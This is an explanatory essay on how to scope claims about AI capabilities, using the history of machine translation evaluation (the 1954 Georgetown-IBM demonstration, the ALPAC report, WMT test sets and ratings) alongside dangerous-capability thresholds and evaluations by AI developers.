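# Scoping broad AI capability claims: lessons from the history of machine translation evaluation

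## How translation systems and AI capabilities are tested

Machine translation uses computer programs to translate text or speech from one human language into another. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, and for much of that time they have disagreed about how to judge the quality of a system. Nobody can test a system on every sentence in a language, and most sentences have several acceptable translations, so there is no single correct version to score against. Researchers therefore score a system's translations of a sample of texts and draw a conclusion about the system as a whole.

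People test general-purpose AI models in much the same way, but with different material. When a company says that its model can do a biologist's work, or that the model could not help an amateur make a weapon, the evidence is a limited set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. Translation researchers have had longer to learn how such conclusions go wrong, and they publish a lot of their raw data, so outsiders can study the mistakes.

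### One sentence through a translation test

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses a line about a caterpillar to show how to set up its rating software. The source text, or text to be translated, begins "Die sehr hungrige Raupe schlüpfte" ("The very hungry caterpillar hatched"). The system outputs are translations from three models.

An automatic metric is a program that scores outputs without a human judge. Evaluators who use one usually start by paying a professional translator for a reference translation of the same text. Suppose the reference here is "The very hungry caterpillar hatched". The best-known metric, BLEU, dates from 2002 and counts the word sequences that an output shares with the reference.

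| System output | Longest run of words shared with the reference | What a reader would probably object to |
|---|---|---|
| The famished larva hatched | 1 | Odd wording |
| The hungry caterpillar hatched | 3 | "Very" is missing |
| The very hungry caterpillar ate | 4 | The wrong thing happens |

Counting shared sequences ranks the third output highest, even though it is the only one in which the caterpillar doesn't hatch. A single sentence is an unfair test of BLEU, which was designed for whole collections of text, where such scoring errors partly cancel out. Many evaluators now prefer learned metrics such as COMET and MetricX, which are neural models trained to predict human quality ratings. Some need no reference translation.

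Human raters can follow a protocol called Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which they mark each stretch of text that contains an error, label it minor or major, and then give the passage a score from 0 to 100. "Ate" would presumably count as major and the missing "very" as minor. Zouhar and colleagues describe a score of 85 or more as meaning that the full meaning has come across in natural language, 45 to 60 that the text is usable only after substantial revision, and 20 or less that someone should translate it again from scratch. ESA is cheaper than Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a related protocol in which annotators also classify each error by type and a formula turns the marks into a score.

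The evaluators then average each system's scores over the test set, the fixed collection of inputs given to every system, and rank the systems by their averages. Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators rate ten Japanese versions of 97 English passages, three versions at a time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.2, a professional human translation 81.3 and the weakest system 64.5.

Even the choice of how to average ratings can change a system's rank. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) assembled translations from the output of seven models and entered them in a contest with 44 systems in the relevant languages. Their entry scored 75.8 and came thirteenth when the ratings were averaged over passages, but the same ratings put it twentieth, with a score of 67.4, when they were averaged within each document first. The entry did worst on transcripts of speech, which had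 more weight in the second average. Each transcript counted as one passage while a software document could contribute up to 37, so transcripts made up a fifth of the passages but two thirds of the documents.

### WMT, and what "general" translation means there

That contest was part of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which began as a workshop in 2006. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) describes that year's shared task, in which the organisers gave every team the same texts to translate from French, German and Spanish into English, and from English into those languages. They scored the results with BLEU and also asked people to judge fluency (how well the text reads) and adequacy (how much of the meaning survives). The main task has kept that basic form for twenty years, and in 2026 it covered 23 translation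 directions, including Czech to German and English to Northern Sámi.

Both universities and companies enter systems. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists systems from Amsterdam, Charles University in Prague, Cohere, Yandex and Samsung in the 2026 programme. The organisers add commercial translation services and popular AI models that nobody has entered. Some of the people and companies behind the task have a stake in the results. Tom Kocmi, the contact for the task, is also first author of Cohere's entry, and several companies that build translation systems help pay for the test translations and human ratings. Publishing the outputs and ratings is a reasonable safeguard because rivals can recompute the results, as Kanojia and colleagues did.

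Translation systems have changed several times. Early ones applied handwritten dictionaries and grammar rules. Statistical systems, which dominated when WMT started, used large collections of human translations to estimate which phrases tend to correspond. Neural systems replaced them in the second half of the 2010s, using a single network trained to turn a sentence in one language into its translation. Most entrants now begin with a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text that can translate when prompted. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of Amsterdam's entry, which uses LLMs to generate a series of candidate translations and then compare them in pairs by voting. Another 2026 entry, for English and Northern Sámi, still used the oldest approach, dictionaries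 and rules.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes in the most detail how a campaign runs. The organisers collected recent texts, which systems were less likely to have seen in training, and used only texts originally written in the source language. For news, speech and social media, they used a model to estimate how hard each document would be to translate, and kept the hard ones. Translation agencies produced the reference translations. Thirty-six teams submitted translations and the organisers collected 24 more sets. This was too many for people to rate, so the organisers used a combination of automatic metrics to pick about 18 systems for each language pair. Annotators, mostly using ESA, then scored a selection of passages.

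In the final table, some systems receive a range of ranks, such as fifth to tenth, instead of a single place. This happens when a significance test does not rule out chance as the explanation for the differences between a system's average and those of its neighbours.

The human ratings overturned part of the automatic ranking. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on the automatic metrics in all but one language pair, but annotators placed it well below the best systems. The organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that the automatic scores might be biased and that the human ranking would replace them. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) had reported much the same outcome for a different system the year before, in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. WMT (2026) dropped the preliminary automatic ranking for 2026 and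 planned to have people rate every entry except obviously broken ones.

Until 2021 the main task was news translation. News suited the organisers because its sentences are grammatical and of reasonable length, and neither translators nor raters need specialist knowledge. As systems improved, Kocmi, Bawden and colleagues worried in *Findings of the 2022 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT22)* (2022) that developers were fitting them to news, for instance by training on the test sets of earlier years. The organisers announced in WMT's *translation task* (2022), "We are shifting the WMT focus on testing general capabilities." They tested systems on news, product descriptions, social media and conversation, using about 500 sentences of each where they could find that many.

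This was a real improvement, though "general" overstates the range of what was tested. Kocmi and colleagues listed medicine, patents and law among the possible domains, but chose ones that raters without special training could understand. Later campaigns added speech, fiction and school exercises, and the 2026 campaign also required systems to follow instructions about tone, terminology and formatting. A system can still win the general task without having translated a contract or a drug leaflet. The organisers say that how to test general translation ability is itself a research problem, and that testing everything is nearly impossible.

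### From a threat to a release decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause serious harm, for example in biology or cybersecurity. Developers run most of these tests before releasing a model, sometimes with government institutes or outside specialists. Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, shows the usual sequence.

Testing for dangerous capabilities starts with a description of the threat. Anthropic's policy was concerned with models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to obtain and use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. No one can test that directly, so evaluators use tasks that stand in for part of it. In one trial, Anthropic asked people to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards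 removed. Graders marked the plans against a list of criteria, and the plans written with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those written without it.

A score like that means little without a threshold, the result at which the developer must add protections or hold the model back. Anthropic judged that this result, together with its other test results, was uncomfortably close to the threshold, so it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stronger filters against weapons-related requests. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, on the same day under its ordinary rules.

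Developers can claim that a model has a capability at a stated level (a rule-in claim) or that it lacks that capability (a rule-out claim). Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 could help an amateur build a weapon, but it did not claim that the model could do so. Rule-out claims are harder to support because a poor score may only reflect poor elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to draw out a model's best performance.

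### From a score to an ability

WMT produces a ranking of translation systems, while a dangerous-capability evaluation leads to a decision, but in both cases people take a score on a sample of tasks as a sign of an ability that extends to tasks outside the sample. Researchers who study measurement use the term "construct validity" for the extent to which a score is evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure.

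The inference can fail at the sample, the metric, the comparison or the report, and one recent claim illustrates all four. In November 2026, the Tencent Hunyuan Team announced in *Hy-MT3* (2026) that the largest of its new translation models had the best overall performance of all the models it evaluated "in non-thinking mode", meaning without reasoning before answering.

The "overall" claim is based on an average of four equally weighted benchmarks. One of them covers translation between Mandarin and five languages or varieties used in China, including Tibetan, Uyghur and Cantonese. The model leads its nearest rival, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, by half a point, and it would not lead without that benchmark. Qwen3.8-Max scored higher on the WMT26 texts, from which Tencent left out the three directions into Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi.

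Tencent also designed the main metric, which uses two language models as judges. One of the judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also received the top score among all the models, including thinking models. Under a second metric with a different judge, it came fourth, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot. This is a good reason not to rely on the first metric alone, though it does not prove that the judge favoured its own output.

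Tencent's model outscores Moonshot's Kimi-K3.1-Pro only when Kimi runs without thinking. Kimi averaged 86.0 without thinking and 92.1 with it, against 88.5 for Tencent's model. Tencent included this condition in its claim and defends it on the grounds that its model is much cheaper to run. People who repeat the claim tend to drop the condition and call Tencent's model "the best translation model", which Tencent's own figures contradict.

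The same four questions apply to the weapons trial. Writing a plan is only part of carrying one out, the scores depend on the graders' criteria, the effect depends on what the comparison group was allowed to use, and "could not rule out" easily becomes "can" in a headline. These questions can be answered only after someone has written down the exact claim, and they are best taken in order, from the sample to the report.

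## Writing down what the claim covers

### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences and a computer printed English translations. The *New York Times* and several other newspapers ran the story on their front pages the next day. Few of their readers had heard of a computer doing anything besides arithmetic.

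In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, John Hutchins pieced together how the system worked. Leon Dostert, who directed Georgetown University's language institute, ran the project jointly with IBM, which supplied the computer and a programmer. Paul Garvin, a linguist at Georgetown, handled the linguistics. The system had a dictionary of 250 entries, some of them only word stems or endings, and six rules. Under most of the rules, the computer checked a code on a neighbouring word and then either chose between two English equivalents or swapped the order of two words. For example, the stem "ugl-" could mean "coal" or "angle", and a code on the ending that followed it determined which one the computer printed.

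IBM reported more than sixty sentences, and Hutchins has traced 61. Many were about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes". Journalists preferred the general ones, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". Dostert and Garvin selected the sentences themselves, and the dictionary contained only the words used in those sentences.

Some of the codes worked for only one or two sentences. The Russian verb "yavlyayetsya" has many translations, but Garvin allowed only "appears" and "constitutes". The computer chose between them by checking the word before the verb. Garvin coded "Vladimir" for "appears" because the sample included "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". If someone had added the word for "director" to the dictionary and typed the Russian for "Vladimir is the director", the translation would have begun "Vladimir appears". Michael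 Zarechnak, another member of the Georgetown group, later pointed out that the sample had no negatives, questions or compound sentences.

Hutchins does not think the demonstration was a fraud. The program really ran, and with more nouns in its dictionary it could have translated many more chemistry sentences of the same few patterns. But the dictionary entries and codes for the general sentences had no use beyond the demonstration.

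The forecasts went far beyond this. Dostert said that "five, perhaps three, years hence" computers might well be translating in important areas of several languages. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that scientific and technical literature in general might take as many as a hundred rules. The *Christian Science Monitor* reported that IBM and Georgetown expected machines to handle "all languages" within a few years. But Dostert added that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book at one end and get an English book out at the other.

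Nearly every press report mentioned the system's 250 words and six rules. But readers could assume that a small vocabulary only needed more words, and the *New York Times* said that there were no foreseeable limits to the number of words the device could store. Readers needed to know that the same people had fitted the sentences, the dictionary and the rules to one another. A Soviet prototype built by 1956 was also small, with about a thousand words in each language, but its designers recorded the grammar of each word and kept the rules separate from the dictionary so they could extend it to new subjects. At Georgetown, a larger team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

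By then the project had funding from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) through the National Science Foundation, with about $400,000 over three years and nearly $1.5 million later. Hutchins believes American agencies in general accepted the optimistic forecasts far too uncritically.

### The ALPAC report

Ten years later the agencies funding this research asked for an independent opinion, and the National Academy of Sciences appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) is famous for its negative verdict, but it also contains some of the first serious measurements of translation quality.

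The American Institutes for Research tested people on different English translations of Russian physics documents. Readers of raw machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. After an editor corrected the output, the gaps shrank to 3%, 11% and 13%, respectively. In the earth sciences, editing hardly helped comprehension, which was 25% lower than with a human translation for raw output and 23% lower for edited output.

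John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, ran the other experiment. He took four passages from a Russian book about machines and thought, drew 36 sentences at random from each, and collected six translations, three by people and three by machines. Eighteen Harvard students without Russian and eighteen readers of Russian rated the sentences for intelligibility on a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 meant that the general idea became clear only after considerable study. The students' average ratings were 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for the human translations and 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73 for the machine translations. Carroll measured fidelity indirectly, by asking raters how much they learned from the original after reading the translation. The more they learned, the less faithful the translation was. Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human ones, so Carroll warned that a reliable average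 needs a fairly large sample.

ALPAC also looked at cost and speed. The Air Force had human editors correct the output of its machine translation system. This cost $36 per thousand Russian words, compared with $33 for outside translators, and an average document took 109 days. A government translation service promised 50 pages in 15 days, and translators were looking for work. The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

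That conclusion depends on the committee's definition of machine translation, which required a program to produce useful text without human translation or editing. The Air Force system therefore didn't qualify, although in the summer of 1964 it was processing about 103,000 Russian words every working day.

The committee printed passages translated by four recent systems beside eleven sentences from the 1954 system, and remarked that the older samples were more readable. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls this comparison perhaps a major flaw, because the recent systems were general-purpose, and two were still experimental, while the 1954 system was a demonstration built for a restricted set of sentences. The criticism is only partly fair, since the committee did describe the early text as "simple, or selected" and the early results as deceptively encouraging. However, it did not explain how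 closely the 1954 program was fitted to its sentences.

A better objection, from Hutchins, is that the committee considered only the US government and military's need for translations from Russian, and ignored other languages and the needs of business. Outsiders nevertheless took the report as a verdict on the whole field. Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science*, suggested that the report might give machine translation "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". Hutchins says that it ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, although a few projects carried on and others had already stopped. He agrees with the committee that the quality of machine translation was poor.

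The narrow focus suited an agency deciding how to buy Russian translations. It was much less suitable for deciding whether to fund research over the following decades, since that decision also depended on other languages, other users and how far the technology could improve. The committee favoured continuing "in the name of science", but saw no practical reason to do so.

### The parts of a scoped claim

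A scoped claim has eight parts, and both episodes show what happens when people leave them out.

The task covers what the system does and what people do for it. ALPAC treated editing as a sign of failure, while the Air Force treated it as a stage of production, so they could disagree about whether the same machine "translated". The population of inputs is all the texts the claim is about, and the test set should be a sample of them. In 1961 Ariadne Lukjanow, who had left Georgetown to start a company, led a demonstration that produced excellent translations from *Pravda*, but her group refused to let anyone try another Russian text. The claim should list languages or domains separately, because without statistical evidence that skill carries over, a buyer can infer little about French law from a good result in Russian chemistry.

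The quality standard is the level of performance that counts as success. ALPAC thought a translation should meet the needs of the person requesting it, and that polishing one for a handful of readers wasted money. The comparator is whatever the system has to match or beat, and changing it can reverse a conclusion. At $36 per thousand words, the Air Force system was cheaper than the Air Force's own translators, who cost $40, but more expensive than outside translators. A 2018 claim that a system had reached human parity also depended partly on the choice of comparison.

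Conditions of use include who operates the system, how they prepare the text and what help they have. The system version and settings matter because a system can keep its name after its method changes. According to Hutchins, many researchers wrongly believed that Georgetown's later systems used the 1954 approach, and thought less of the systems as a result. Finally, a claim needs a date. ALPAC's doubts were reasonable in 1966, but sixty years later professional raters scored a language model's Japanese translation slightly above a human translator's.

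For 1954, what was tested differs from what people said about it in every part of the claim. The right-hand column draws on Dostert's statements from 1954 and 1955, the newspaper forecasts, and a press account reprinted in Hutchins (1994).

| Part | What the team tested | What people said |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Converting single typed sentences | Translation, though not yet of whole books |
| Population of inputs | About sixty statements that the team had selected | Scientific and technical literature in general, with perhaps a hundred rules |
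| Languages or domains | Russian to English, mostly a few patterns from chemistry and some general statements | Seven broad fields; "all languages" within a few years |
| Quality standard | None stated | "Good English"; "authentic, and clear translation" |
| Comparator | None | Human translators, whose work also needs stylistic revision |
| Conditions of use | Russian in Latin letters on punched cards, with every word already in the dictionary | No human intervention and no need for editing |
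| System version and settings | An IBM 701 with 250 entries and six rules | A method that would grow with its dictionary, on a purpose-built machine |
| Date | 7 January 1954 | Three to five years later |

A scoped version would have read something like "In January 1954 our program translated about sixty Russian sentences that we had chosen while building it. We expect it to handle new chemistry sentences with the same patterns once we add the words, but we have not tested it on any other sentences." Dostert could still have used that claim to ask for money.

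### From a phenomenon to a claim

AI researchers often make claims about abilities that are harder to define than translation, such as reasoning. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmarks support such claims. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, up to 2024, and used a keyword search and a language model to narrow them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then checked those papers, kept 445 that introduced a benchmark, and answered the same list of questions about each.

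In the review's account, researchers start with a phenomenon, choose a task to represent it, score the task with a metric and then make a claim about the phenomenon. For GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is solving school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics. They are less comfortable with treating its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning", because a model can also fail through poor reading or arithmetic, or succeed because it has seen similar questions in training.

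Construct validity comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for traits, such as personality, that they couldn't observe directly. It has several aspects. A test has face validity if it looks like a reasonable measure, and content validity if its tasks represent all the important aspects of the ability. Ecological validity concerns how closely the tasks resemble real use. The 1954 test had plenty of face validity, since it involved translating Russian sentences into English. It had little content validity as a test of translating scientific writing, because scientific writing contains negatives and compound sentences and the test sentences did not.

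Bean and colleagues report that 78.2% of the papers defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that researchers use the term in several ways or have no clear definition. "Harmlessness" is a typical example. The counts in the appendix, 225 contested and 203 widely agreed, would instead put the contested share slightly above half.

Sampling was often weak too. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means using whatever material was easy to get, another 27.0% relied on it partly, and only 17.1% used any random sampling. Convenience sampling can distort a test in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, the questions in AIME, an American mathematics exam, use numbers that suit students without calculators, so a model's score on them does not predict how well it will handle larger numbers.

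Of the papers, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure of what it was meant to test. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers and agreed only 49% of the time on whether a definition was contested and 38% on the sampling method. They agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper defined its phenomenon at all, which is barely better than chance for a yes-or-no question. The questionnaire may have caused some of the disagreement, but the results also suggest that experts can read a benchmark paper closely and still be unsure what the benchmark measures. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

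Reviewers judged that 435 papers made claims consistent with the scope of their own definitions and that only 18 did not, so contradiction between the two is rarely the problem. A paper that defines its subject broadly can make broad claims and remain consistent, even if its test items cover very little of the subject.

### The wording of a capability threshold

Developers of the most advanced models set their capability thresholds in published safety frameworks. The wording also matters outside the companies, because laws in California, New York and the European Union build on such frameworks, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" threshold cannot be deployed until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development.

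The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the April 2025 version's High threshold for biology and chemistry. A model meets this threshold if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Assistance is "counterfactual" if it goes beyond what the novices could have had without the model.

| Part | What the threshold specifies | What its wording leaves open |
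|---|---|---|
| Task | Helping someone create a threat | Which stages of the work testers must examine |
| Population of inputs | Nothing specific | Which agents, steps and questions to sample |
| Languages or domains | Biology and chemistry, known threats only | How different a variant must be to count as new |
| Quality standard | "Meaningful" help that enables success | How large an improvement is meaningful |
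| Comparator | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 | How to recreate that situation today |
| Conditions of use | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Time, money, laboratory access and active safeguards |
| System version and settings | "The model" | Which version, with which tools and how much prompting effort |
| Date | 2021, for the comparison only | How long a result remains valid |

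This claim is much better than the one from 1954 because it identifies the user and sets an unusually exact baseline. Fixing the baseline at 2021 keeps the standard from weakening as chatbots improve, because help still counts even if a rival's model already offers it. With that baseline, a trial whose control group can use today's chatbots does not test the threshold directly and may understate the model's effect.

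The quality standard is the weak point because two testers could agree on every result and still disagree about whether the help was "meaningful". OpenAI can settle this and other open points elsewhere in its framework or in its test reports, but people usually quote the threshold alone.

A model can meet the High threshold for cybersecurity by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this wording vague and objects that models might greatly strengthen human attackers well before they automate anything. Defining the threshold by these tasks could therefore leave out a danger it is presumably meant to catch.

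In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One reason was an upcoming system called Astra. OpenAI had placed earlier models at High for cyber capabilities, but had concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra.

Even careful authors can miss an ambiguity. Anthropic set a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or doubling the productivity of researchers. The two can differ a lot, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic clarified the definition in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April. By 8 July the policy had reached Version 3.4, so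 citations of its thresholds need a version number.

### How narrow a claim should be

A claim can be scoped so narrowly that it is useless. "On 7 January 1954 an IBM 701 translated these 61 sentences" is safe from criticism, but it would not have helped anyone decide anything. Critics of scoping can fairly add that people run tests to learn about cases they haven't tested.

A claim should cover what the decision depends on. The CIA had to decide whether to pay Georgetown to extend its method, so it needed a claim about new sentences. An outsider could have written fifty sentences about chemistry, and the team could have counted how many came out right and how many new rules the rest required. If each new batch of sentences needed nearly as many new rules as the last, a hundred rules would never be enough for scientific literature. A.F.R. Brown, who later worked on French at Georgetown, built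 his system in roughly this way, adding procedures for one sentence and then testing them on another.

Different decisions can need different claims about the same system. Someone deciding whether a Russian article is worth translating properly can use clumsy English, but a chemist who plans to repeat the article's experiment needs a better translation. The claim that the system "translates Russian" is too broad for the chemist, and neither reader is helped by a claim that covers only a list of 61 sentences.

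A decision about a dangerous capability often requires a claim wider than any test. A company considering a release needs to know what novices could do with the model, and a score on a set of biology questions covers only part of that. The company should state the wider claim, say which part the tests support, and give its reasons for the rest. If it narrowed the claim to fit the questions, its decision would still depend on the wider claim, but nobody would have written that claim down.

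It can also be reasonable to leave some words vague. OpenAI could not have known in 2025 exactly which tests would suit the models of 2027, and developers could have aimed to stay just below a fixed score. But someone eventually has to decide what "meaningful" means for a particular model. If the company records that decision before it sees the results, it cannot adjust the standard to fit the results.

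## Choosing test material that covers the claim

Once a claim specifies a population of inputs, testers have to decide which of those inputs to use. They list the ways the inputs differ, choose which differences the test set will represent, and write down what it leaves out.

For translation, the list includes language, direction, domain, length, difficulty and kind of input, such as typed text or recorded speech. Direction is listed separately from language because a system that reads Icelandic well may write it badly. If a company claims that its system handles 16 language directions, eight domains, three ranges of length, and both text and speech, the claim covers 768 combinations. At 9,000 words for each, the test set would contain about 6.9 million words, and people would have to rate every system's translation of them.

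Testers therefore sample across some dimensions and fix others. Fixing a dimension does no harm if the claim states the same restriction. For example, a test on typed text is good evidence for a claim about typed text.

### The WMT25 test sets

Kocmi and colleagues considered full coverage infeasible for WMT25, so they selected texts from three source languages. They aimed for about 9,000 words in each domain, divided into 60 to 100 passages, so that no domain would dominate the average. An agency that mostly translates news would want to give news more weight rather than weight the domains equally, and could compute its own average from the published ratings.

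| Dimension | What the English test set contained | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Language and direction | English into 13 languages, with human ratings | Translation into English |
| Domain | News, fiction, speech and social media, with dialogues for some directions | Medicine, law and patents, among others |
| Length | Passages of roughly 100 words within longer documents | Whole books and isolated phrases |
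| Difficulty | News, speech and social media texts selected for being hard | Ordinary texts in those three domains |
| Kind of input | Text, video with an automatic transcript, and screenshots of posts | Scanned or handwritten pages |
| Date | Mostly material from early 2025 | Older writing |

Some of the material came from very few sources, which the word counts don't show. The English fiction has 9,921 words in 85 passages, but they all come from two chapters of one amateur story on the website Archive of Our Own. Dividing the chapters into more passages gives raters more to score but doesn't add a second author. The Japanese fiction consists of two stories from 1938 and 1942, also by a single writer. The English speech has almost the same number of words as the English fiction but comes from 62 video clips, so it is a much broader sample of its domain. The English news texts are 14 opinion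 pieces, which the organisers preferred to plain reporting because the style is more complex.

Domain labels can also change meaning between languages. For English, "social" meant public threads on the social network Mastodon. The organisers could not find enough Czech threads, so they used private messages that people had typed into a Czech–Ukrainian translation service and agreed to share.

WMT25 gave systems whole documents, or long opening sections of them, so that raters could judge each passage in context. Some language models lost paragraph breaks when they translated a document in one go. GPT-4.1 kept them in 97.1% of documents and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 27.1%. When a model failed, the organisers split the document and had the model translate each paragraph separately. That was a sensible way to get a complete set of translations, but a model's final score therefore does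 not show whether it can translate a whole document in one go.

### Selecting hard texts

By 2024 the best systems had become too good for the test. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) reports that in WMT24 the best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100, and the top English-to-Spanish systems made hardly any errors. When all the strong systems score near the maximum, disagreements between raters can easily hide the differences between systems.

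The obvious remedy is to use harder texts, but someone has to find them. Proietti and colleagues define a text's difficulty, for a given system and target language, as the score a human rater gives the translation, so a lower score means a harder text. Test organisers need to estimate difficulty before anyone has translated the text, so the researchers trained a neural network, Sentinel-src-25, on source texts from earlier WMT campaigns and the scores their translations received. Given only a new source text, the network predicts how well systems will translate it.

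The WMT25 organisers scored each document by running this program on every paragraph and averaging the predictions. They kept the hardest documents, then read them and removed anything garbled. For speech, they started with about 2,700 YouTube videos in each language and took one clip of 30 to 50 seconds from each. They discarded 90% of the clips after estimating their difficulty, then removed about two thirds of the rest by hand. They gave raters only half of the test set, choosing the passages where the systems' translations differed most.

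The difficulty estimates are crude. Proietti and colleagues tested them with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings by counting how many pairs of items appear in the same order in both. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They computed it for each system and target language, then averaged the results. Sentinel-src-24, a version trained without the WMT24 data, scored 0.182, which means it put about 59 of every 100 pairs of texts in the right order, ignoring ties. Ranking texts by word count scored 0.121, and asking GPT-4o to judge difficulty scored about 0.08.

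No method that gives each text a single difficulty score could have done better than 0.224, because texts that are hard for one system or language may be easier for another. A weak estimator can still be useful with a large pool of texts, since the selected texts only need to be harder on average, not ranked in the right order.

Selecting hard texts changes what an average score means. Suppose a pool contains 900 easy documents and 100 hard ones. Systems A and B both score 96 on the easy documents, but A scores 80 and B scores 70 on the hard ones. On a random sample, A would average about 94.4 and B about 93.4, a gap of one point instead of ten. The hard set is better for finding out which system is stronger, while the random sample is better for telling a customer with similar documents what to expect. Someone who reads the ten-point gap as the difference in everyday quality will overestimate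 it tenfold. Similarly, if the test texts were harder in 2025 than in 2024, a lower average in 2025 doesn't show that systems got worse.

Selecting hard texts also tends to select long ones, so the test set partly tests how well systems handle length. Proietti and colleagues found early signs that their method picks texts that are particularly hard for one commercial translation service and less so for Gemini 1.5 Pro, though this could be chance. Texts that are hard for machines are also not always hard for people. The difficulty ranking for a human translator correlated with those for four systems at 0.11 to 0.14, while the systems' rankings correlated with each other at 0.15 to 0.22. A test set built this way may therefore favour the human translator over machines.

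The organisers had too little fiction to select by difficulty, and they suggest this is one reason fiction received the highest scores of any domain. Rating a small random sample from each original pool along with the hard texts would show how much of such a difference comes from the selection, and would give readers an estimate of performance on ordinary texts.

### Languages on a list

WMT25 included Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, for the first time. The best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 9.8 out of 100 for translating English into Maasai, and the professional human translation scored 9.6. On the scale described earlier, a translation that scores 20 or less needs redoing from scratch.

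The official ranking places Gemini alone in first and the professional human translation alone in second, because a significance test found a difference between them. But the ratings behind this ranking are doubtful. On a set of passages that all four raters scored, the average correlation between two raters was only 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

Low agreement alone would not be enough to dismiss the Maasai result, since raters of Chinese reached only 0.23 and their scores look plausible. The Maasai result is so hard to believe because the human translation received almost no credit either. The raters also marked fewer errors per passage in Maasai (1.4) than other raters did in Bhojpuri (3.7), a language of India and Nepal for which Gemini scored 94.9. This is not necessarily a contradiction, because a single mark can cover an entire passage. The translation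 may have been terrible, or the raters may have misunderstood the scale or lacked the necessary skill, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

The problem also affected the choice of systems for human rating. For Maasai, the organisers picked systems with an automatic metric that counts the characters and words a system's output shares with a reference translation, and that reference was the human translation that later scored 9.6.

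Kocmi and colleagues conclude that Maasai translation is largely unusable, and observe that systems often produced Swahili instead. The Swahili output is good evidence of failure, but the scores cannot show how good the rest was. WMT no longer listed Maasai among its languages for 2026.

By contrast, the low scores for Egyptian Arabic, also new in 2025, are meaningful. Several systems scored below 5, but the human translation scored 78.5, GPT-4.1 scored 77.0, and the raters agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.96. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task called for the Egyptian variety. A company that lists "Arabic" as a supported language doesn't make this distinction.

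Translation systems now claim to support far more languages than they once did. In 2022 Meta presented No Language Left Behind (NLLB), a model for translating between 200 languages. The project also produced a test set, FLORES-200, for which people translated sentences from English-language Wikimedia sites. It covers 204 combinations of language and script and more than 40,000 translation directions, according to *LingBench++* (2025). Meta could therefore compute an automatic score for every language on its list. That is much better evidence than many such claims have, but human raters judged only a small fraction of the directions.

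The sample covers a great many languages but is narrow in every other respect. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) describes FLORES+, the current version, as having 2,009 distinct sentences. Every language has the same sentences, so adding a language adds no new topics. Because the sentences were originally written in English, a test from Nuer into Kabiyè, two African languages, uses translated text on both sides. WMT avoids this by using only texts originally written in the source language.

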